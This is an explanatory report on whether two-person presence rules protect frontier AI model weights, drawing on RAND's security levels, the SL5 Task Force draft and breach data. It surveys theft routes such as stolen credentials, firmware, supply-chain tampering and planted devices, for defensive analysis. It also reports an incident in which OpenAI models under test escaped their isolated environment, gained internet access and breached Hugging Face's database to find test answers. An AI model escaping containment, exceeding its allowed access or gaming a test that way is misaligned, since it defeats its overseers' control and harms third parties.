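# Do two-person physical presence rules protect frontier AI model weights?

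## What is a two-person presence rule, and who proposes it for model weights?

A two-person presence rule requires at least two authorized people to be physically present whenever anyone is with a protected asset, and each must be able to see what the other does. The US military applies this kind of rule to the secret keys that encrypt its communications. Since 2024, two groups have proposed it, in somewhat different words, for the computers that hold the weights of frontier AI models. A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, and its weights are the learned numbers that make up the trained model.

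The two groups that propose the rule are RAND, a US research organization, and the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry effort that is turning the highest of RAND's five levels of protection into a working standard. Both reserve the rule for that level. At lower levels, operators restrict entry, guard the doors and log who comes in, but one approved person may still be alone with the machines. Readers can easily miss this difference because official documents use "two-person control", "two-person integrity" and "dual authorization" loosely, sometimes for the same thing.

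### Why a copy of the weights is enough

A developer trains a model by passing very large amounts of data through it and gradually adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. The weights are the product of all the developer's spending on data, computing power and algorithmic work. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which provided the framework for most later proposals, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023.

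A thief who copies the weights avoids almost all of that cost. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together. RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing power costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Many more employees know the architecture than handle the weights, and an engineer could reproduce it from memory outside the building. A thief might also be able to infer it from the weights.

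Copying model weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft for some time and cannot undo it afterwards. The developer can watch for dangerous requests and suspend accounts only on servers it controls, so it can do neither when a thief runs the model elsewhere. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

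A thief could also use an imperfect copy. Developers can compress a model by storing each weight with less precision, and RAND says that versions with only four bits per weight still perform decently. It also says that a quarter of the weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities, because many models now consist of partly separate "experts". RAND is less worried about very small portions, such as one percent, but warns that this judgment may change.

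None of this applies to a model whose developer has published the weights, because guarding one copy is pointless when anyone can download another.

### Where the copies sit

The weights of a frontier model in use are rarely in one room. RAND considered five settings in which a developer has to protect them:

- **Training.** Large numbers of accelerators, the specialized chips that do the calculations, hold the weights between them while training runs. The training software also saves regular snapshots, called checkpoints, to separate storage, so that a fault does not destroy weeks of work.
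- **Research on trained models.** Researchers load the weights to fine-tune the model (to train it a little further for some purpose) or to study how it works internally.
- **Internal deployment.** The developer's own staff use the model.
- **Public deployment.** Customers send requests over the internet to inference servers, the machines that run the finished model. These need the weights in memory to answer.
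- **On-premises deployment.** A separate organization runs the model independently, on its own site.

Backups add more copies of the weights. A company that serves customers from several regions needs inference servers in each region. If it rents those servers from a cloud provider, the provider's employees control the building.

The number of copies also depends on how well the company tracks them. At the second-lowest level of protection, RAND accepts that a company's internal network may hold several untracked copies, for example because researchers have moved the weights to another server for convenience. It asks the company either to block such copies or to search for them regularly. One level up, the company must keep the weights in a few centrally managed locations, and researchers can no longer copy them on their own initiative. Even then, RAND expects there may be separate copies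 for training, research and production.

Whether a presence rule covers every copy of the weights matters more than how the rule is worded. RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies" as a separate route to theft. A company that posts two people at its best-guarded storage but leaves a backup in an ordinary server hall has gained little protection against a thief who knows about the backup.

The size of the protected area varies too. RAND calls the environment inside the line of defense the "protected setup", which can be a single device or a whole data center. Keeping two people beside one locked cabinet during an occasional repair is a modest demand, but the same rule would change staffing across an entire data center where technicians replace failed parts every day.

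### What the rule requires

The Committee on National Security Systems, a US government body that sets security policy for national security systems, included the idea in its 2015 glossary, known as CNSSI 4009. NIST's *two-person control* entry reproduces the definition. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes the security standards that US federal agencies follow.) The wording goes back to a Defense Department instruction, and it contains four conditions:

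- At least two authorized individuals take part.
- They keep the material under continuous surveillance and control.
- Each of them can detect incorrect or unauthorized procedures in the task at hand.
- Each of them knows the security requirements that apply.

The third condition is the most demanding, and people who describe the rule as "two people in the room" tend to leave it out. Suppose a technician opens a server to replace a failed drive, and a security guard stands beside the technician throughout. The guard can confirm that the technician entered with permission and left on time. But if the guard cannot tell a routine replacement from someone attaching a copying device, the arrangement does not meet the definition. The second person needs a clear view of the work, enough technical knowledge to follow it, and an understanding of what the procedure allows.

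"Two-person integrity" is a closely related term from the handling of cryptographic keys. A military training text, *Two-Person Integrity*, describes it as a measure that prevents anyone from accessing keying material alone. Two authorized people must be constantly present while anyone handles the keys. The containers have two combination locks, and no one person may hold everything needed to open a container. The equipment has two locking devices and a physical barrier.

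The locks make the rule harder to break without being noticed. If the two people merely promise to stay together, one of them can return later alone. Two locks prevent this if each person holds the combination to only one. A data center could similarly use a door that opens only with two badges, although it would not stop one of the pair from leaving early.

A different kind of control requires approval from two people but does not require them to be in a particular place. One example is dual authorization, control AC-3(2) in SP 800-53, NIST's main catalogue of security controls. An organization that adopts it chooses certain privileged commands or actions, and its systems carry these out only with the approval of two authorized individuals. The control text does not require the two to share a room. NIST advises organizations to consider rotating the duty, so that the same two people do not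 always approve each other's requests, and to consider what happens when an emergency needs an immediate response. When software enforces this kind of control, requiring approval from two or more people before it carries out a sensitive action, it is usually called multi-party authorization.

Two people can satisfy multi-party authorization without satisfying a presence rule, and vice versa. If an engineer working alone asks to export a file and a colleague approves the request from home, they satisfy multi-party authorization but break a presence rule. If two technicians stand together at an open server and one of them attaches a device to it, they meet the presence rule's attendance requirement, but nobody has had to approve the action through software.

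The official names do not distinguish between the two arrangements. In its discussion of AC-3(2), NIST gives "two-person control" as another name for dual authorization. But NIST's glossary entry for *dual authorization*, taken from a different publication (SP 800-172, revision 3), requires the "presence and actions" of at least two authorized persons, and repeats the condition that each must be able to detect improper procedures. A company that reports "dual authorization" or "two-person control" over its weights therefore may or may not require the second person to be in the room and able to follow the work.

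### RAND's grades of attacker and levels of security

RAND matches its proposals for physical security to the attackers they are meant to stop. It sorts attacks into five grades of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the attacker's resources and skills. Each grade includes all the abilities of the grades below it. RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the grade of attack each should withstand.

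| Security level | Attacks it should withstand | Who might carry them out |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers, and more experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | OC2: professional, opportunistic efforts | Individual professional hackers, and capable groups on low-priority or untargeted work |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organizations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
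| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, with the top states able to run over 100 such operations a year |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The most capable states, in the handful of operations that matter most to them |

The grades describe operations, so the same intelligence agency can appear in more than one row, depending on how much it wants a particular model. RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" most or all of the relevant attacks, but for SL5 it says only that someone could plausibly claim this.

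To decide which defenses belong at which level, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. The experts helped score how feasible each attack was for each grade of attacker, from 1 to 5. RAND generally placed a defense at the lowest level where the matching attack scored above 1, then adjusted the placements in further rounds with the experts.

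The scores for physical attacks are among the less certain ones. The experts' answers varied widely on unauthorized physical access and on spies recruiting staff, but they largely agreed about ordinary hacking, such as exploiting unpatched software or stealing passwords. They also disagreed more about SL4 and SL5 than about the lower levels, and the most controversial measures were those that would seriously hurt productivity, collaboration and culture. RAND does not single out supervised access here, but a rule that requires a second qualified person at every visit seems to be one of those measures. RAND describes its levels, which are not a compliance standard, as benchmarks for calibration.

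### What RAND asks for in the building

At SL1, RAND asks for little more than the data center of an ordinary cloud provider. At SL2, it requires the data center to have guards, admit only authorized people, and restrict and log visitors. A company that keeps its weights with a standard cloud provider already meets the first two requirements. RAND leaves insiders out of the SL2 threat model but warns that they are one of the biggest remaining risks at that level.

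RAND's rules first address insider threats at SL3, where the requirements for the building also become much more specific. Every path from a public space to the machines must pass through at least two locked entryways or manned checkpoints at all times. The AI company or a high-end security firm must run physical security, not the building's owner. Staff frequently sweep the premises for intruders (for example, every hour) and carefully search for unauthorized devices (for example, every month), and testers try to break in.

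These measures keep outsiders away from the machines. They do little to stop an employee who is authorized to pass both checkpoints, and RAND mostly addresses that risk with other controls. Authorized users may work with the weights only through interfaces that make copying difficult. RAND caps the number of people with each kind of access: 100 for flexible access with limited output, 50 for direct access on an isolated network, and 20 for the ability to make copies. At least two people must approve changes to sensitive code, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve each intentional copy of the full weights. This multi-party authorization does not require the approvers to be in the same place.

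One of RAND's options at SL3 comes close to the situation a presence rule addresses. An engineer may work freely with the weights, running any code, on a computer with no network connection and no usable ports, in a room where security staff make sure no storage device enters or leaves. RAND considers this promising for work that needs the most flexibility, but warns that ensuring people carry no digital technology may become harder over time. The option does not require a colleague in the room, so the protection depends on the search at the door and the sealed ports.

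At SL4, guards and digital systems cover all access routes to the protected setup, so that "no single individual or pair of individuals" can reach it without further approval or validation. The operator records every entry in both a paper logbook and the security system. No one may bring phones, laptops or USB sticks near the setup. The machines may not share a room with untrusted devices, so the AI company can use a cloud service only if it offers at least a separate room for the company's hardware.

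RAND's SL4 rule is stricter about entry than a two-person rule because it also covers pairs. If two authorized employees conspire to steal the weights, a two-person rule lets them in, but SL4 still requires a third party or a separate system to approve or validate their entry. SL4 is weaker than a presence rule against one approved person acting alone, because its text covers only reaching the setup. An engineer who has obtained the further approval could go in alone and work unobserved.

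RAND closes that gap only at SL5, with a measure it calls "supervised access for everyone". No one, including authorized staff, may interact with the system without other trusted and authorized personnel. RAND does not use the phrase "two-person rule", but the measure has the same effect of requiring at least two authorized people for every interaction. Multiple armed guards protect the area at all times. Staff regularly inspect every device on the isolated network, for example weekly, for drill holes, bugs and replaced cables. They also physically remove or disable cameras, antennas and USB ports.

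RAND asks for people who are trusted and authorized but, unlike the official definition of two-person control, does not require them to be able to recognize an improper procedure. "Supervised" suggests that the second person pays attention, but a company could technically meet the requirement with someone who doesn't understand what the engineer is typing.

Supervision also matters more at SL5 because RAND allows external connections to the isolated network only where production depends on them. Staff do everything else locally and in person. This restriction is meant to give hackers fewer ways in, but it also means that more legitimate work takes place within reach of the machines.

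### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. The SL5 Task Force started work in March 2025 to make it achievable. The Institute for Security and Technology, the non-profit that houses the task force, says on its page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that the group brings together decision-makers from AI companies, data center operators, chip providers and security researchers. Its stated aim is to make SL5 an option. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), one of the task force's two leaders, spoke of enabling US AI companies to deploy SL5 within three years. The companies would still decide whether to deploy it.

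The task force published a first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026. The draft starts from NIST's SP 800-53 and adds requirements for AI. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and leaves many others for later versions. Under the draft, the most sensitive work takes place on a network with no outside connection. Within that network, "Weight Enclaves" contain the systems with direct access to the weights, and only tested and cryptographically signed code may run there. Each enclave must fit inside a single facility, but a company may have more than one enclave.

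All of this network's hardware, and every place from which people use it, must be inside a "Red Zone", a hardened area modeled on the rooms where US agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence. Its walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier. People enter through a vestibule with two interlocking doors and sensors that detect anyone slipping in behind someone else. Motion detectors cover the space inside.

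In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues sort staff into five sensitivity levels, the highest of which is for "custodians" of the weights. Only custodians may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and "two authorized individuals must be present at all times". They call this two-person integrity. Everyone else, including vendors and staff at the second-highest level, needs a continuous escort by a custodian, and the operator logs everything they do. Of the proposals for model weights discussed here, only this one explicitly requires two people.

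The wording leaves several points for a later version to clarify. "At all times" presumably means whenever anyone is inside a Red Zone, not that the zone may never be empty, because Thiergart and colleagues elsewhere set alarm response times for protected material that staff lock away while a space is unoccupied. It is also unclear whether an escorted visitor counts as one of the two people. A vendor's repair technician may not be an "authorized individual", so on a strict reading a repair would need two custodians. As in RAND's report, the rule itself doesn't require the second person to understand the work. Custodians go through background disclosure, interviews and rescreening every 13 months, but these test whether they are trustworthy and don't prepare them to recognize a suspicious change to a server.

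The rule's scope may be its biggest drawback. The network can extend to remote offices (the draft mentions San Francisco as an example), and those offices must then be Red Zones too. Taken literally, the rule would prevent a researcher below the highest sensitivity level from sitting at a terminal there without a custodian as escort all day. This is manageable for a server hall that people visit occasionally, but hard to imagine for an office full of researchers without many more custodians or a narrower rule.

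The draft covers approvals separately, under NIST's AC-3(2). Companies decide which commands need two people's approval, focusing on operations that involve the protected models or the keys that encrypt them. At least one custodian must take part in any operation on the weights. Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing this with either software that waits for several approvals or cryptography in which each person holds only part of a secret. They justify the requirement partly on the grounds that a company cannot check its employees' backgrounds as thoroughly as a government can. The same reasoning would support the presence rule, although they do not make that argument there.

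A company that followed the draft would need both controls. It is uncertain whether any company will follow it. The draft thanks Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and OpenAI's chief information security officer, among others, but this does not imply that they endorse everything in it. The draft therefore does not show that AI companies have accepted a two-person rule.

### Designs that keep people out

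Some newer designs instead reduce the number of visits. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities for running already trained models. They rely on strict partitioning between parts of the system, data diodes (devices that let data pass in only one direction) and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as designed. RAND now argues that operators can build such facilities with proven technology. This is a more confident position than it took on SL5 in 2024, but it covers a narrower task. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because its constraints make it unsuitable for most other uses.

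RAND lists limited connectivity, fixed software and "restricted physical access" among those constraints. Its public summary of the design does not mention a second person. The March 2026 slides *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* contain similar choices: fixed software with no networking, restricted physical inputs, and "minimal on-site presence" for people.

This is an alternative to pairing people up. If the software never changes and nobody needs to log in at the machine, employees lose most of their reasons to be near the weights and most of their opportunities to misuse that access. RAND's 2024 report suggested that production models should eventually run inside specialized versions of a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses secret keys without revealing them. The specialized version would hold the weights themselves, and no individual or group could do more with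 them than a few predetermined operations.

Restricting access makes visits rare, but someone still has to install machines, replace failed parts and remove old equipment. For those visits, restricted access is a weaker requirement than a presence rule because it does not by itself prevent the visitor from being alone.

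## How can weights be stolen without anyone entering the building?

A thief can copy weights remotely by logging in with someone else's password, exploiting a flaw in the servers' software, or tampering with something the company later installs. The weights then leave over a network, and two people standing beside the server have no reason to notice. How much this weakens the case for a presence rule depends on how often thieves would choose remote methods over entering the building. There seems to be no public count of attempts to steal frontier weights, so the evidence has to come from expert estimates, thefts of other kinds of data, and a few known leaks.

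### RAND's 38 routes

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, which it calls "attack vectors", and sorts them into nine categories. On its 1-to-5 scale of feasibility, a score of 1 means a single attempt has up to a 20 percent chance of success. Each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80 percent.

The table below gives the range of scores in each category for the two strongest grades, OC4 and OC5. RAND describes an OC4 operation as roughly 100 experienced people working for a year with up to $10 million, and an OC5 operation as 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion.

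| Category | Example | Vectors | OC4 scores | OC5 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | Exploiting software that nobody has updated | 4 | 4–5 | 5 |
| Compromising existing credentials | Tricking an employee into giving up a password | 4 | 3–5 | 4–5 |
| Undermining the access control system | Breaking the login or encryption software | 4 | 2–3 | 2–4 |
| Bypassing the main security system | Finding a forgotten backup | 3 | 3–5 | 3–5 |
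| AI-specific attacks | Exploiting flaws in machine-learning software | 5 | 2–5 | 3–5 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | Tapping a cable | 3 | 2–4 | 3–5 |
| Unauthorized physical access | Breaking in, or attaching a device | 7 | 1–4 | 2–5 |
| Supply chain attacks | Tampering with a supplier's product | 3 | 3–5 | 4–5 |
| Human intelligence | Bribing, blackmailing or planting an employee | 5 | 3–4 | 5 |

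Seven of the 38 attack vectors that RAND lists, or 18 percent, involve unauthorized physical access. This share is not an estimate of how many thefts would be physical, because the list includes each vector once, regardless of how often thieves use it. The share also depends on how finely RAND chose to divide physical access into vectors.

Nine attack vectors have the top score for OC4, the standard operations of leading state agencies. They include social engineering (deceiving people into giving access), exposed passwords, less secure copies of the data and tampering with suppliers. None of the nine is in the physical access or human intelligence categories. Direct physical access to sensitive systems, the vector closest to what a presence rule addresses, scores 3.

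The gap narrows at OC5, where twenty vectors have the top score, including all five kinds of human intelligence and two kinds of physical access. The claim that most plausible theft is remote is therefore stronger for ordinary state operations than for the few top-priority ones. RAND and the SL5 Task Force propose a presence rule only against those top-priority operations.

RAND's scores are also easy to misuse because they assume an average technology company with only basic security (SL1), not a hardened facility. If a developer closes most of its network routes, a larger share of the remaining risk will come from physical routes and insiders, even if those attacks become no easier.

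Success in RAND's sense can also mean completing just one step of a theft. A thief who needs three independent steps, each with an 80 percent chance of success, will complete all three only about half the time. Repeated attempts raise the chance of success. An attack with a 20 percent chance per attempt will succeed at least once in five independent attempts about two-thirds of the time.

Even some of the seven physical vectors take place away from the servers, where a second person in the machine room would not see them. One is leaving an infected USB stick where an employee will find it. RAND traces the malware that infected the US Defense Department in 2008 to a USB device from a parking lot on a base in the Middle East. Another is gaining access to an employee's laptop or phone at home, in a hotel room or at an airport.

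### Stolen credentials

Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens a computer uses to recognize an authorized user. A thief with a researcher's credentials can access any file the researcher can, unless another control distinguishes between them.

A 2025 campaign against customers of Salesloft Drift, an add-on for the business software platform Salesforce, followed this pattern. According to Verizon's yearly study of data breaches (2026), attackers obtained the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' Salesforce accounts and used them to take the customers' data from Salesforce. Neither the data nor the tokens were stored on the victims' premises.

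If the files had been model weights in a rented data center, the only event in the machine room would have been a server responding to a request. A second person there could not have told the theft from normal work. The places to catch it were the login system, which could have required further proof of identity, and the network, where monitoring might have flagged an unusually large transfer.

Verizon traces many of the cloud incidents reported in 2025 to missing second login factors, credentials nobody had replaced, and accounts with more access than they needed. In one dataset, 37 percent of organizations had at least one administrator account on rented computing infrastructure without a second login factor, though frontier AI companies may well do better.

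Some credentials would give a thief far more access than others. Experts told RAND that even in systems with many layers of defense, a few people in operations or legal departments may have emergency access to very sensitive material, such as all the relevant encryption keys. RAND is particularly concerned about these accounts because they bypass many other defenses and some of their holders are not technically trained.

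Attackers rarely steal credentials at the data center. In the breach of LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, attackers exploited a flaw in software on an employee's personal computer. They recorded what the employee typed, including a password that they then used to reach sensitive company material.

### Flaws in software and firmware

An attacker without a password may be able to get in through a programming error. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that such software vulnerabilities had become the most common way in, accounting for the start of 31 percent of breaches in the year to October 2025. They overtook stolen credentials for the first time in the study's 19 years.

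Companies are slow to fix these flaws. In Verizon's data, 35 percent of the instances of flaws that attackers were already known to exploit remained unfixed after 28 days, up from 27 percent a year earlier.

AI systems add weaknesses of their own. RAND describes much of the software used for machine learning as less secure than most engineers are used to, partly because the field moves so fast. It cites, for example, flaws in Ray, a framework that many leading AI companies use to run their models. The flaws let attackers compromise models, reach sensitive data and mine cryptocurrency on the victims' computers. In January 2024, researchers also disclosed a flaw in graphics chips that let one program read data another had left in the chip's memory, possibly including model weights.

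Neither kind of attack changes anything a person beside the machine could see. The server stays in its rack with the same cables attached, and only monitoring software or someone examining the right logs can detect what the attacker's program does.

Firmware, the software built into a device, gives an attacker deeper access. Many servers have a management controller, a small separate computer on the main board that lets administrators restart the machine or reinstall its software remotely. It works below the server's operating system, so an intruder who controls it may escape security tools that run on the server. Two people in the room might notice a machine restarting for no apparent reason, but this would be a weak warning in a hall with thousands of servers and frequent maintenance, and an attacker might not need a restart.

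A visitor with tools can also alter firmware by hand, which a competent second person could observe, but nobody in the room can see the same change made over the network. A company therefore needs a way to check that firmware is genuine, regardless of who was in the room.

### Tampered supplies

An attacker can also tamper with a product that the victim trusts, so that the victim installs the malicious code. RAND gives the example of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models. An attacker replaced a component of its prerelease Linux version with a malicious package, which extracted sensitive data from the systems that installed it.

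When an attacker tampers with a supplier's software, the second person might be present at an important step, unlike in a credential theft. Suppose two custodians install an update together on an isolated server. They check that it is the right version, that it came from the approved supplier and that the paperwork is in order. If the update was tampered with at the supplier, it may still pass all these checks. The official definition of two-person control requires each person to be able to detect an incorrect procedure, but here the custodians are correctly installing a compromised product. Testing the software before installation gives the company a better chance of finding the tampering.

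Verizon put the share of breaches involving outside companies at 48 percent, up from 30 percent a year earlier. The figure covers flaws in a supplier's product and data stolen from a supplier's servers as well as deliberate tampering, so it is a broad measure of how often the weak point lies outside the victim's own organization.

### When there is no network connection

The SL5 Task Force's draft would put the most sensitive work on a network with no outside connection. This removes the easiest remote routes, but remote theft is still possible because staff have to carry some data in and out.

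RAND reports that the security company ESET identified 17 families of malware that used USB devices to reach isolated networks over a 15-year period. ESET suspected that states were behind all of them, and many had operated for years before anyone found them. Isolation can also fail by accident. One expert told RAND that classified US networks that test for this had about 300 unintended communications with the outside a year. Even so, RAND rates digital access to an isolated network as hard, with a score of 2 for OC4 and 4 for OC5.

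In the USB cases, the person who enters the building is an employee who doesn't know the device is infected. A second person who sees a colleague plug in a permitted stick won't be suspicious. If the rules ban such devices altogether, the second person can catch the problem, because any stick is then a visible violation.

Thieves outside the room can also pick up the small amounts of radiation, sound and heat that electronic equipment gives off, which vary with what the equipment is doing. Researchers have used $3,000 worth of equipment to recover decryption keys through a wall this way. Many experts consider the method too slow to extract full model weights, but a stolen key may unlock an encrypted copy obtained elsewhere. Guards and shielding address this risk, but having people watch one another inside the room does not.

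A customer can learn something about the weights just by using the model. Researchers have recovered one component of several OpenAI models through ordinary paid access. An attacker can also train a new model to imitate the original's answers, a process called distillation, but this doesn't reveal the original weights. RAND scored both methods at no more than 3 even for the strongest attackers, although its experts disagreed widely about the first method and expected the techniques to change quickly.

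### Known leaks, and thefts of access

RAND cites two leaks of weights, Meta's LLaMA in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024, and neither required any of these techniques. Meta had given LLaMA to researchers who applied for it, and a copy then appeared online. Mistral's chief executive attributed its leak to an employee of a customer with early access. In both cases the developer had already given the weights to someone else, so a two-person rule at its own servers would not have prevented the leak.

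Two cases are too few to show how a state would go about it, and a careful theft might never become public.

Much of the criminal activity reported in 2026 involves access to models rather than copies of them. In what security researchers call "LLMjacking", criminals run an AI model on someone else's account or server, and the victim pays the bill. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua, relaying the Financial Times, reported in *FT* (2026) that access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sells on underground markets at discounts of up to 97 percent. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the developer blocks the account. In other cases, criminals and state-linked groups break into companies' cloud servers and install their own models there. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said one such case involved a Chinese espionage group.

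These thefts take place entirely over networks, but a developer can still cut off stolen access to its own service. Cheap stolen access probably gives ordinary criminals much less reason to steal the weights. It would not satisfy a government that wants a permanent copy beyond the developer's control, and a government is also the attacker most able to send someone into a building.

### What breach statistics can and cannot show

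Data breach statistics are the closest proxy for how often thieves turn up in person. RAND cites an analysis of more than 20,000 breaches that US government bodies had made public, in which almost 12 percent involved some physical element. It warns that the analysis may define "physical" differently than RAND's report does.

The newest figures point to network attacks even more strongly. Verizon examined 22,624 breaches and found hacking in 64 percent, malicious software in 63 percent and deception of people in 21 percent. A breach can involve more than one of these. Lost and stolen assets, such as laptops and documents, accounted for 88 breaches, or about 0.4 percent.

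The 12 percent and 0.4 percent figures aren't directly comparable, so the difference between them doesn't show a decline. Verizon's category covers only things that went missing, so it would probably not include someone who attached a device to a server and left it there. Most of its cases aren't thefts, since insiders losing their own devices was roughly four times as common as stealing. The number also depends heavily on what victims can prove. Verizon recorded 525 such incidents but confirmed data exposure in only 17 percent of them, compared with 82 percent in the previous edition.

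A larger problem is that both samples could miss thefts of weights. Companies disclose breaches largely because laws require them to tell people whose personal data they have lost. Model weights are not personal data, so a company that lost only weights might never appear in a list of disclosed breaches. Verizon's sample draws on police, insurers and firms that investigate incidents, so it includes only breaches that somebody noticed. Of those breaches, 48 percent involved ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, so the victim hears from the attacker. A spy who had copied a model's weights would try to keep the company from finding out.

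State-affiliated attackers appear in close to 15 percent of breaches in the data, but the data include only breaches that someone discovered. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND concludes that anyone who relies only on detected operations will underestimate what such attackers do.

Hidden operations may rely on physical access more or less than the known ones do. Spies may prefer networks because an agent in a building can be caught, and RAND accepts that physical attacks are often considered riskier. But it points out that where a site is easy to enter, a capable adversary can anonymously hire local criminals and run almost no risk itself. States also combine physical and digital methods. A 2013 Washington Post article cited by RAND described US plans to place millions of "implants" of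 both kinds in foreign systems.

The statistics show that most discovered data thefts happen over networks, so it would be a mistake for a developer to neglect its network defenses to pay for a second person in the server room. But the statistics don't show what share of a determined state's attempts to steal weights would involve someone entering the building.

### How AI has changed remote attacks

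Until recently, the evidence suggested that AI helped attackers do familiar things faster. Verizon worked with Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to study 793 people or groups that Anthropic had caught using Claude for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and February 2026. The typical one sought help with about 15 techniques. Fewer than 2.5 percent of the techniques were rare, meaning at most one known hacking tool used them. Anthropic placed less than 1 percent of the 793 in its two highest risk categories. Verizon concluded that companies needed to keep pace with faster attacks but did not yet need to reinvent their defenses.

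That conclusion may already be out of date. Verizon acknowledged in its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), that its data predates the latest advances in frontier models.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability in an isolated environment and had reduced their usual refusals for the test. According to OpenAI's account in ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, the models escaped that environment, gained full internet access and reached Hugging Face's production database, where they looked for answers to the test. They exploited at least one flaw that the people responsible for fixing it didn't know about. Hugging Face said the breach had exposed internal datasets and user credentials.

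The models weren't trying to steal weights, and nothing in these accounts indicates that they took any. The incident is still relevant because they got through the defenses of two technology companies without anyone visiting either. It also began inside OpenAI's network. A presence rule is designed for watching people in the room, but here the intruder was software that OpenAI had chosen to run.

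The incident also casts doubt on some of RAND's 2024 scores. RAND gave individual professional hackers a 2 for finding and exploiting a previously unknown flaw, and organized criminal groups a 4. If attackers can use a model for that work, the difference between those groups will shrink and more attackers will be able to attempt a remote theft. OpenAI's test does not prove this has happened, since one of the models was unreleased and ordinary customers do not get versions with reduced refusals.

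Criminals are already trying to automate their attacks with less capable tools. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026) describes an attack program, found by the security company Symantec, that looks for unprotected AI models and uses them to plan and carry out further break-ins. Its operators had instructed it to work for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval. Symantec learned of the program when it connected to a decoy, which received more than 127,000 outside requests while it was monitored, mostly attempts to find exposed models or use stolen keys. The researchers said the individual techniques were not new, but warned that combining them in one program lowers the skill an operator needs.

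A stolen frontier model would be more useful for this purpose than a hijacked account. In *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards become "effectively meaningless" once people can download a model's weights. The same would be true of a stolen copy, so whoever took the weights of a model that is good at hacking could remove its refusals and use it in another remote theft.

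## What can one person do alone with a server that holds weights?

Someone standing at an open server can bypass software controls that a remote thief has to defeat. RAND says that in most cases an attacker can turn physical access to a system into meaningful access to the sensitive information on it. Passwords, monitoring and limits on outgoing data all depend on the hardware doing what its owner expects, and a visitor with tools can change it.

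A lone visitor might steal a storage drive, leave behind a device or an altered part, or tamper with a machine while it runs. Encryption protects well against a stolen drive but much less well against a hidden device. Intel and AMD, which make most server processors, say their protections for running machines don't cover physical attacks of the kind researchers demonstrated in 2025. This exclusion is the strongest technical argument for a presence rule.

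### Carrying off a drive

RAND noted in 2024 that some frontier models were already one terabyte or larger, and a single modern server drive can hold that much. Server drives usually slide out from the front so that technicians can replace a failed one quickly. Removing one probably takes less than a minute. Large storage systems often spread each file across many drives, so one drive might hold only fragments of the weights, but a thief could take several.

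A stolen drive also gets around limits on network traffic. At SL4, RAND wants hardware to cap everything that leaves the protected setup over a network, for example at 5 percent of the weights' size per year. At that rate, copying all the weights over the network would take 20 years, but a thief could carry them out on a drive in one visit. Tighter network limits therefore give a company more reason to watch what people carry out.

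Encryption at rest makes the data on a drive unreadable without a key. RAND asks for it from SL2 upward, with at least 256-bit strength and a separate key management system. Nobody can realistically guess such a key, so a thief who takes only the drive gets nothing useful. The protection fails if the key is stored on the same server, or if the thief learns it some other way. RAND describes attackers who copy an encrypted drive and use a hidden camera to collect the password. A thief could also keep the drive for years in case the key leaks.

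A company that throws away storage devices without wiping or shredding them gives attackers an easy and low-risk opportunity, according to RAND. A two-person rule that applies only inside the server hall would not cover a drive in a bin outside it.

An observer can easily see someone pull out a drive, but it is harder to tell whether the removal is legitimate, because technicians replace failed drives all the time. The observer would need to check the work order and follow the old drive until someone destroys it. Other controls can provide most of this protection. A server normally reports a missing drive immediately, and a search at the exit may find the drive. If the company encrypts its drives properly and keeps the keys elsewhere, a second person adds little protection against this kind of theft.

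### Leaving something behind

RAND argues that encryption alone can't stop an attacker with physical access, because it protects data only until a legitimate user unlocks them. A short visit may be enough for the attacker to install a device or program that records a password or key the next time an authorized person uses it, or that extracts the data while that person has them open.

An intruder can tamper with a machine without understanding its data or staying until someone uses it. RAND gives the example of attackers who posed as overnight janitors at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London and installed keyloggers, which record what people type, in an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. RAND also cites a 2019 Yahoo News report about Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear program. According to that report, a mechanic allegedly plugged a USB device into the control systems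 or an engineer's device.

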